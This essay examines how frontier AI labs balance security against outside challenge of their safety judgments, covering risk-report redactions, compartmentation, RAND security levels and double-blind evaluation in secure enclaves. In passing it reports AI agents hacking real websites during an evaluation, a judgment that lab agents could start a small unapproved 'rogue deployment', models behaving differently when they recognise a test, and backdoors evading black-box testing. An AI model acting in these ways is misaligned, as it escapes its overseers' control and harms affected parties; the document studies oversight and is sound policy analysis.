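# Security at frontier AI labs and outside challenge of their safety judgments

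## What labs keep secret and what a critic needs to see

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each lab decides largely for itself whether a new model is safe enough to use internally and to sell. It bases that decision on a safety judgment, which is an estimate of how much severe harm the model could do, given the safeguards around it. The public is affected by the decision but sees only part of the evidence, because labs withhold material that would help thieves, rivals or people planning violence.

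External challenge means scrutiny of a lab's safety judgment by people it does not employ, who are free to disagree. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to involve outsiders. The first is that close-knit teams fall into groupthink, with members keeping doubts to themselves and explaining warnings away. The second is that a lab competing on speed also decides when its own product is too risky to release, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. But each critic who knows a lab's secrets well enough to argue about them is another person who could leak them or have them stolen by a hacker.

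### How a lab reaches its judgment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect in July. A risk report is a lab's written argument, with evidence, for how much danger its models pose. Labs also publish system cards, which are technical documents that accompany individual models. A risk report covers all the models a lab offers, plus some it keeps internal, and must determine an overall level of risk.

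Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the assessment. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case relies heavily on the argument that rival models would pose much of the danger anyway.

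Anthropic's argument starts from threat models, which are specific ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each one, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they tend to behave, what safeguards it has and how well those safeguards work. It then estimates the remaining danger and explains whether the benefits justify it.

A lab's risk assessment ends in a rating of a word or two. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, AI systems doing serious damage by acting against their makers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own arguments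 probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to allow for uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Senior people in the company had argued both ways, and two competent outsiders could also read the evidence and choose different ratings. On a separate question, how far AI could automate research, Anthropic was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

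### Testing a model, auditing a company, challenging a conclusion

Outsiders already do a fair amount of work on AI models, and most of it never touches the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. A frontier AI audit is third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, using non-public information. (They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how little the auditor has to take on trust.)

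A tester can score a model on hacking tasks and publish the result without reading the lab's argument for why that score is tolerable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, observes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern those models internally. Scores from such tests are therefore weak evidence about a lab's internal practices.

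Auditors get more access, but they too can leave a lab's conclusions about risk unexamined. Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The check covers only procedure, so Anthropic could pass with a badly mistaken risk rating if the right people had signed it on time. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports a newer promise, under which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors may also be unable to challenge the companies' conclusions, because being hired does not by itself give them permission to write that the danger is greater than the company thinks.

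Challenging a conclusion means writing a sentence like that one and giving reasons for it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, did a version of this when it found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

### What labs withhold, and what goes dark

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training and design methods that would help a rival build a comparable one. Labs guard both through compartmentation, which limits each person to the secret information their task requires. In security plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described several levels of clearance, role-based access to training techniques, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights.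 Anyone who needed the weights would get temporary access after more than one person approved it.

Anthropic also redacts its risk reports, removing material before they go to a wider audience. At least 200 employees receive the full final text, and staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The public version can have more removed. The contents list of Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, shows one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

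Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It says the list is not exhaustive, and it promises to disclose each redaction and to try to justify it briefly, though often at a very high level. The table below also has a row for avoiding embarrassment, a motive that every company has but Anthropic does not list.

| Material | Harm if it gets out | Safety claims outsiders cannot check without it |
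|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief has the model for good, can train away its safeguards and can run it unwatched | That the model's inner workings show no sign of hidden aims; that its safeguards would survive retraining by a thief |
| Algorithmic secrets | A rival company or hostile state builds a comparable model sooner | That training did not reward deception, or teach the model to make its reasoning look innocent |
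| Details of security defences | Attackers learn where the gaps are | That thieves could not take the weights; that monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent |
| Hazardous biological or cyber findings | Readers gain a usable method, a software exploit or a way round the filters | That the model gives weapon-makers or hackers little real help; that the filters stop them |
| Unreleased plans | Competitors react, and the lab may breach contracts | That the rating covers the strongest model in use; that safeguards will be ready before the next one |
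| Merely embarrassing facts | The lab loses face, customers or lawsuits; nobody outside is in more danger | That safeguards worked in practice; that staff followed the rules; that the lab notices its own failures |

A critic often needs to see much less than a lab keeps secret, even when the claim at issue depends on algorithmic secrets. One important safety claim is that people can catch a misbehaving model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. That claim fails if the model can do long reasoning silently. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, cites architecture information showing that each company's most capable model cannot carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down. It also relies on statements that the companies had not deliberately trained that reasoning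 to look legible. These two facts about design and training are far less than someone would need to build the model. The second is weaker evidence than the first because METR had to rely on the companies' word.

How well a security defence works depends on its details. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic listed ten controls protecting its weights, redacted the caveats on six of them, and did not identify which six. A reader learns that two people must approve access to the weights, but not whether that rule has an exception. Anthropic also withheld the simple ways of disabling its internal monitoring, partly to keep them out of future AI models' training data. Both decisions seem defensible, but they leave the public unable to judge how strong the security is.

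Biological findings raise a similar problem. To dispute a claim that a model offers little help with a weapon, a critic would want the test questions, the model's answers and the experts' grading. But a good set of questions is also a guide to the hard steps in making the weapon. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason.

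Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model if its existence is secret. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff use heavily but which it has no plans to release. Under its policy, Anthropic must cover an internal model in a risk report only if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it covered before. Whether it must disclose a model this way therefore depends on a safety judgment that nobody outside the company has seen.

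Embarrassing facts may be the most valuable category for a critic. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February, while the filters were still off, it had published a rating of "very low", which it has since corrected to "low". Disclosing the gap while it was open would have helped attackers. Anthropic disclosed it after closing it, when the remaining harm from publication was mostly to the company's reputation.

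Outsiders, though, cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. Anthropic had its Claude model review the August report with access to internal messages and documents. The review, which Anthropic published, ranked one fully redacted incident among the most informative about model alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of it. Readers of the public version cannot tell which row of the table that incident belongs in.

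### How little of this requires the weights

Much criticism requires no secret information. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worked through the 186 public pages of Anthropic's August report and disputed several steps on logic alone. Anthropic had listed eight pathways by which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely. Mowshowitz objected that addressing these eight gives little assurance about dangers Anthropic hadn't thought of. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a model going badly wrong. In one evaluation, the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

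But several of the claims behind Anthropic's view that it would have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment were, in his view, hard to evaluate from outside. Better records of which tests Anthropic ran, what it left out, and what the transcripts look like would probably help more there than a copy of the model. METR's similar complaints about the February report concerned a staff survey's small sample and poorly framed questions, and one missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR needed the survey results to find these problems, and the model's weights would not have helped.

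Some challenges require using the model itself, but a lab can allow that without handing over the weights. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, four labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how they use and monitor AI. On that basis, METR judged that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

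The few remaining questions are about the weights themselves. A researcher might want to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or retrain the model to see how quickly its safeguards stop working. Both require running computations on the weights, which the researcher can do on the lab's own machines.

Anthropic's policy contains a usable test of whether a critic has seen enough. A report is "significantly redacted" if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers of the public version unable to meaningfully judge whether they agree. The test's weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust applies it, rather than the critic. A finding of significant redaction makes outside review compulsory only if the company has also concluded that its models cross its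 threshold for automated AI research. The trust can request a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The comparison with intelligence agencies

AI labs have only a few years of experience with this problem, so the much longer record of intelligence agencies is useful. These agencies also reach uncertain conclusions from evidence they cannot publish. Few outsiders are qualified to challenge those conclusions, and fewer still have clearance to see the evidence. The agencies have tried several remedies. In the Team B exercise of 1976, for example, the CIA gave outside experts its evidence on Soviet strategic forces and let them write a rival assessment.

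The comparison between labs and intelligence agencies has limits, and the largest is commercial. Pressure to defend budgets and please ministers biases an agency's judgments, but a lab sells the product it assesses. Releasing the product brings in revenue, and delaying it helps a competitor. The lab also produces most of the evidence. It chooses which tests to run on its own model and which results to pass on, whereas a foreign government hides its weapons from both the agency and the outside critic.

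A president or prime minister who doubts an intelligence estimate can demand the underlying files, but most of the people who bear the risk from an AI model will never see an unredacted risk report and have to rely on those who do.

The labs' critics have one advantage over people who assessed the Soviet Union: a reviewer with access to a model can repeat a lab's test, change the conditions and compare the answers. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

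## How tighter security reduces the number of possible critics

Few people can read an unredacted risk report, and stronger security will probably reduce that number. Labs protect secrets largely by limiting how many people know them, which also excludes people who might have noticed a mistake in a safety judgment.

### What Anthropic has locked down

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described several controls on its model weights besides requiring a second person to approve access. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes of weights would take longer and be easier to notice. Staff computers run only approved software, and holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. These controls restrict machines more than people and do little to hinder critics.

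Anthropic began a broader effort in April. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's internal use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave security priority over research where necessary. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

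Anthropic has been slower to restrict what its own researchers can see. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security and safety targets, lists candidate projects from February. One was a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. In another, even internal researchers would use models through an interface instead of handling the raw weights. A third would identify the company's most valuable algorithmic secrets and find extra ways to protect them. Anthropic instead started with a small mock-up of research under extreme security and a way to verify that an output came from a particular set of weights. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run models in some of them soon.

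Insider-threat controls are also expanding. Anthropic wants to move toward what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, notes that monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

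Anthropic has tightened the rules for outsiders too. The three hacking incidents it disclosed in July all happened in a third party's test environment, and Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models. It later asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt practices including sealed environments, checks before each evaluation and live monitoring that can stop a run. The request seems reasonable after three real intrusions, but a large evaluator can meet it much more easily than two academics with a good idea for a test.

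Most critics cannot access some models at all. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. A researcher without an invitation can test Fable 5, but cannot easily find out what the model would do if its filters failed.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how secure a lab should be uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab's defences should be able to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to algorithmic secrets and added measures that restrict who may know them.

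| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Who may know algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No compartments yet |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Teams that need them, largely by informal practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | People on the list for a formal compartment, who sign a separate confidentiality agreement for it |
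| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Members of compartments separated by encryption, with two people required for the most sensitive access |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Vetted staff, none of whom belongs to more than one top compartment |

A lab can aim for one security level for its weights and another for its methods, such as level 4 and level 2. This choice matters a great deal for outside challenge. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and most criticism doesn't require them anyway. Methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and someone could explain a valuable one in a short call, so protecting them means restricting what people can read and whom they can talk to.

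Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think levels 1 and 2 place little burden on an organisation. Staff would begin to notice the constraints at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. Their benchmark for level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of publications, and planting false details in documents to trace leaks. A critic given one of these documents could be misled by the false details. At level 5, they think the ban on belonging to more than one top compartment would be especially hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

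The paper's benchmarks draw on a two-day workshop, worksheets and interviews. Of the 20 workshop participants, the paper lists one with expertise in AI safety and one in AI research, while most of the others came from branches of security. That's a sensible panel for working out how secrets leak, but it is less suited to judging what a lab loses when fewer people can question its safety work. The experts also disagreed sharply about whether the more burdensome measures were worth the damage to collaboration.

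Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions RAND's level 4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks security roughly in line with that level would be needed for a model that could replace the rare experts required to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon, or for one that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's own plan for the weapons case is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3, to more uses of its models. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects and the "eyes on everything" monitoring, but doesn't commit to a RAND level.

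ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic explicitly excludes attacks by state programmes that target the company and by about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 is supposed to deal with insider threats, so ASL-3 covers less than level 3 on this point, despite the matching number.

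The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was stricter. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with version 3, which separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a third-party summary of the announcement, adds a practical reason, citing RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies.

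In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the recommendation of level 4 and of controls that would bind even a chief executive. But he objected that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so by its own account anything less would presumably be insufficient. He also objected that Anthropic decides whether its own safety argument is strong enough. The second objection is especially strong here, because a lab that tightens security asks for more trust while reducing the number of people who can check whether it deserves that trust.

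There is little information about other labs' actual security. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. She stressed that no lab had stated this publicly. Level 5 is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at a detailed standard, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. If Thiergart is about right, labs are now reaching the levels at which security starts to limit who can talk to whom, and most of the loss of critics is still to come.

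### The recent breaches

Labs have good reasons to tighten security. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room he had no authority to enter. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials called it an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with them. OpenAI said it had found the device, traced it to the engineer with help from its own models, reported him and fired him. It had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

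The allegation fits the RAND researchers' view of the risks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or at a conference. A lab can leak a training method this way even if it encrypts all its files.

Anthropic had a different kind of breach. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty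 programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

The two accounts differ mainly over how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Neither account involves the theft of a model. But the intrusion shows that an outside supplier's software can expose a lab even if the lab guards its own servers carefully.

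Contractors can also be a weak point. The Next Web reports that a few people at data-labelling firms used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work this spring. The models included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, running without filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, but the access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained it within 90 minutes.

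These breaches involved an employee, a security firm that Anthropic says broke its rules, and some contractors doing routine work, but no safety reviewers. Labs already accept the risk of leaks from thousands of people because they need their labour, so it would be odd to treat five more reviewers as an intolerable risk. The July incidents are a better reason for caution about outside testers, since they happened in a third party's test environment. But the remedy is better test environments, and a critic who only reads documents doesn't need a test environment.

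Looser security could also make the models more dangerous. Anthropic recommends internal compartments partly to limit the damage a misaligned AI could do inside a lab. Letting every researcher see everything, even for the sake of safety, would at many labs also give that access to the researchers' AI agents.

### How compartmentation changes a judgment

Suppose a small team at a lab concludes that training has not taught a model to disguise its reasoning. In an open research culture, engineers from other teams would read the analysis, and one of them might know of a fault in the training code that undermines it. Under compartmentation, that engineer doesn't see the analysis, because need-to-know access depends on a person's tasks, and challenging another team's conclusions is rarely anyone's task.

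Anthropic discovered a similar fault this year. A fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Several misconfigurations in the software for its training environments caused the error. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with it, but a claim about whether a model's reasoning is trustworthy turned out to depend on details of production code. The people who know that code may not be the people who write the safety case, and each restriction on what they can share with each other makes such an error harder to find.

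The colleagues who remain inside the compartment are less likely to object because they work on the same project, often share the assumptions behind it and may have helped to make the decision. Anyone who does object is also easier to identify. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but if only six people know about a problem, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

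Monitoring may further discourage employees from raising doubts. An employee who copies a document to show a friend on another team a doubtful result can look similar in the logs to one who is stealing it. Employees have probably also noticed that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over their handling of sensitive information, though the three say the dispute was about safety. Security doesn't have to silence people, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards. But someone with a mild doubt is unlikely to file a formal report, and people often find serious mistakes by following up on mild doubts.

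When fewer people can read a team's safety analysis, it reaches executives with fewer objections, which they can easily mistake for agreement. A lack of objections is some evidence that the analysis is sound if 40 people could have read it, but almost none if the only four people who could read it also wrote it. An executive who sees only the final document may not know how many people had access to the analysis.

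Outside reviewers work with evidence that the team selected, which can mislead them even if everyone is honest. Suppose the team wrongly dismissed a strange test result as a software glitch. It will probably leave the result out of the reviewers' material for the same reason, and the reviewers won't catch the mistake because they don't know the result exists and can't ask for it.

Fewer redactions would only partly fix this. For its formal external reviews, Anthropic says it would not cut material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. That is a strong promise, and it goes further than the arrangement for the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, whose redacted passages were to go to "some external reviewers". But even a reviewer who can read a full report cannot see what it omits. To find that, the reviewer needs some freedom to question staff and look through the underlying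 records, the kind of access that worries a security team most.

### A simple model of the trade-off

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but made-up numbers help illustrate how many reviewers a lab might want.

Suppose a risk report contains an error, and each reviewer has a probability *d* of finding it. If *n* reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. Likewise, if each reviewer independently leaks with probability *p*, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

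Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding the error (*d* = 0.3) and a 1% chance of leaking (*p* = 0.01). With five reviewers, the chance that at least one finds the error is 83%, and the chance of a leak is 4.9%. With ten, those chances rise to 97% and 9.6%. Each extra reviewer improves the chance of finding the error by less than the one before, because the others have probably found it already, while the added leak risk stays close to one percentage point. From the eleventh reviewer onwards, each one adds more to the chance of a leak than to the chance of finding the error.

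Those figures hold only if reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Real reviewers may have trained in the same field, read the same papers and worked at the same few organisations. Suppose they all share a blind spot that covers half of all possible errors. Detection then falls by half. Doubling the panel from five to ten raises it only from 42% to 49%, and adding more such reviewers could never raise it above 50%.

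A sixth reviewer without the blind spot, who also has a 30% chance of finding any given error, would raise detection from 42% to 59%. That is a bigger gain than five more reviewers of the original kind would bring, and leakage would rise only to 5.9%.

| Panel | Finds the error | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 independent reviewers | 83% | 4.9% |
| 10 independent reviewers | 97% | 9.6% |
| 5 with the same blind spot | 42% | 4.9% |
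| 10 with the same blind spot | 49% | 9.6% |
| 5 with the same blind spot, plus 1 without it | 59% | 5.9% |

A lab that can admit only a few critics should care more about how they differ than about how many there are. It might replace its fourth expert in AI evaluations with a biosecurity specialist, a statistician or someone who has publicly disagreed with it. Security vetting could make the critics more alike if it favours people the lab already knows and trusts, since they are likely to share its blind spots.

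The model also assumes that only the reviewers could leak. Anthropic already gives its full risk reports to at least 200 employees. If each of them also had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87% without any outside reviewers, and five reviewers would add less than one percentage point. The employees may well be less likely to leak than that, and the reviewers would then add more. Either way, a lab should compare the extra risk from reviewers with the risk it already runs.

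The model also leaves out how much harm a leak would do. A leaked staff survey embarrasses the lab, whereas stolen weights or a method for making a pathogen could endanger a great many people. Catching a serious error might justify a 10% chance of leaking the survey but not a 1% chance of leaking the weights or the method. In the model, every reviewer also sees everything. A lab could instead divide a report by subject, or let people read the most dangerous secrets only in a secure room. This would lower *p*, but it might also lower *d* if reviewers can no longer connect the parts of the argument.

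Finally, the model counts an error as caught once a reviewer finds it, but a lab can read the objection, disagree and release its AI system anyway. If the lab acts on only half of the valid objections it receives, the 97% figure for ten independent reviewers falls to about 49%, and recruiting more reviewers would barely help.

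## Ways to let outsiders examine secrets without taking them away

An access arrangement lets reviewers work with secret material while limiting what they, or someone who hacks them, can take away. Most arrangements make leaks less likely but also make errors somewhat harder to find, and labs and critics have not agreed on how much of that loss is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, reports little consensus on how outside assessments should be run or what they should cover.

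### Remote testing with extra permissions

In the most common arrangement, the model stays on the lab's servers and the tester sends it questions over the internet, as a customer would, but with extra permissions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these permissions by depth.

With black-box access, the tester sees only what the model writes. That can still reveal a lot if the lab switches off its safety filters, shows the raw chain of thought, or supplies a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets the tester fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal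 activity. Labs can offer much of this through an interface too.

Extra permissions help testers avoid false reassurance. A model that gives no useful answer about a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may have learned to refuse. A tester with the helpful-only version is much more likely to find out which. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that clever questions miss. Black-box testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

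Deeper access also creates new ways for secrets to leak. Someone who steals a tester's login may get an unfiltered model. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Testers who work for several labs may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Labs can reduce these risks by logging activity, limiting each account to what the test requires and closing it on a fixed date.

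Outside testers need enough time as much as they need permissions. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones or work out why an old one failed.

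AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, appears from its name to be the standard promised for the launch of Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, a network of independent testing organisations. It requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, and it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties access to the claim being tested, but the standard doesn't specify which permissions are sufficient for which claims, so a lab and a tester who disagree about access could both cite it.

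Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the lab, as financial auditors may do when a company withholds records.

### Why the lab should not see the test

In ordinary remote testing, the testers' questions pass through the lab's servers, where the lab can read them. The lab could then train the model on those questions or adjust its filters to block those particular requests. It could also train on them by accident if they end up in logs that later become training data. The model would then score better on the next test without being any less dangerous.

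This has happened with public tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models, though the leaks may well have been accidental. It also cites a lab that privately tried 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, and deliberately chose the top scorer to publish.

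Labs often promise not to log testers' questions. Outsiders usually can't check whether a lab keeps this promise, and a lab can break it by getting a setting wrong without anyone noticing. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, and a government has good reason to hide its test of weapons knowledge from a company with thousands of staff and contractors.

Hiding the test also has drawbacks, because a lab that never sees a question can't object to its wording or fix the weakness it exposed. Testers could show the lab a sample of the questions afterwards and keep the rest for next time, but they would have to replace the ones they had shown.

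Secrecy can also conflict with safety during the test. If Anthropic did the live monitoring that it now asks of outside cyber testers, it would see the test. The tester or a third party could do the monitoring instead, if Anthropic trusted them to stop a run in time.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. A lab can load a secret model into the enclave and a tester can load secret questions, without either seeing what the other supplied.

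In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages in a way anyone can verify. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip also computes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the fingerprints. The lab and the tester each compare these fingerprints with the ones they expect. If they all match, the lab sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it and sends the results to whoever they chose beforehand.

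The fingerprints matter because encryption alone would not stop a program inside the enclave from copying the questions and sending them out. Anyone who altered the agreed software would change its fingerprint, and the other side would refuse to send its secrets.

But the lab's code for running its model may also be secret, so the tester can't read all of it. The proposed solution is to let the lab black out parts of the code while software checks that those parts use only operations on an approved list. The list would include basic arithmetic, for example, which can't send data anywhere. The tester doesn't learn how the lab combines these operations but knows that none of them can leak the questions.

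Both sides still have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud company will not collude to defeat the scheme. They also have to trust some of the chip's lowest-level software, which is closed to inspection.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that, and the rest was spent getting people to agree. The set-up also left the model's architecture fully visible,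 which no lab would accept for its best model.

A later trial used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing research institute AVERI, where Brundage works, tested the model first. It used questions from MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

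This test was a big step up from GPT-2 and five rows of public data, but some of the protection was weaker than the design intends. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model's code from openly available parts, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services verified the fingerprints, so a tester who suspected Google of peeking would have had to trust it on both of these as well.

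Model size is another problem. The trial ran Flash Lite, a light model, on a machine with a single AI chip. The largest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about a model's design. The organisations that ran the trial also wrote the technical report, which gives no test scores. The report is good evidence that the procedure can work between cooperative partners, but weak evidence about what would happen if one tried to cheat.

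Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended criticism. Both sides must approve the code, which is manageable for a thousand prepared questions but slow for a critic who wants to try a new idea. An enclave also doesn't prove by itself that the lab has loaded the model its customers use. Still, NIST, the US government's standards agency, has announced its own work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

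### Reading documents under supervision

Much criticism of a risk report depends on documents, logs and conversations, and labs can borrow methods from other industries for letting outsiders examine them. Brundage and colleagues list several, most of which cost little compared with building a secure test system for a large model.

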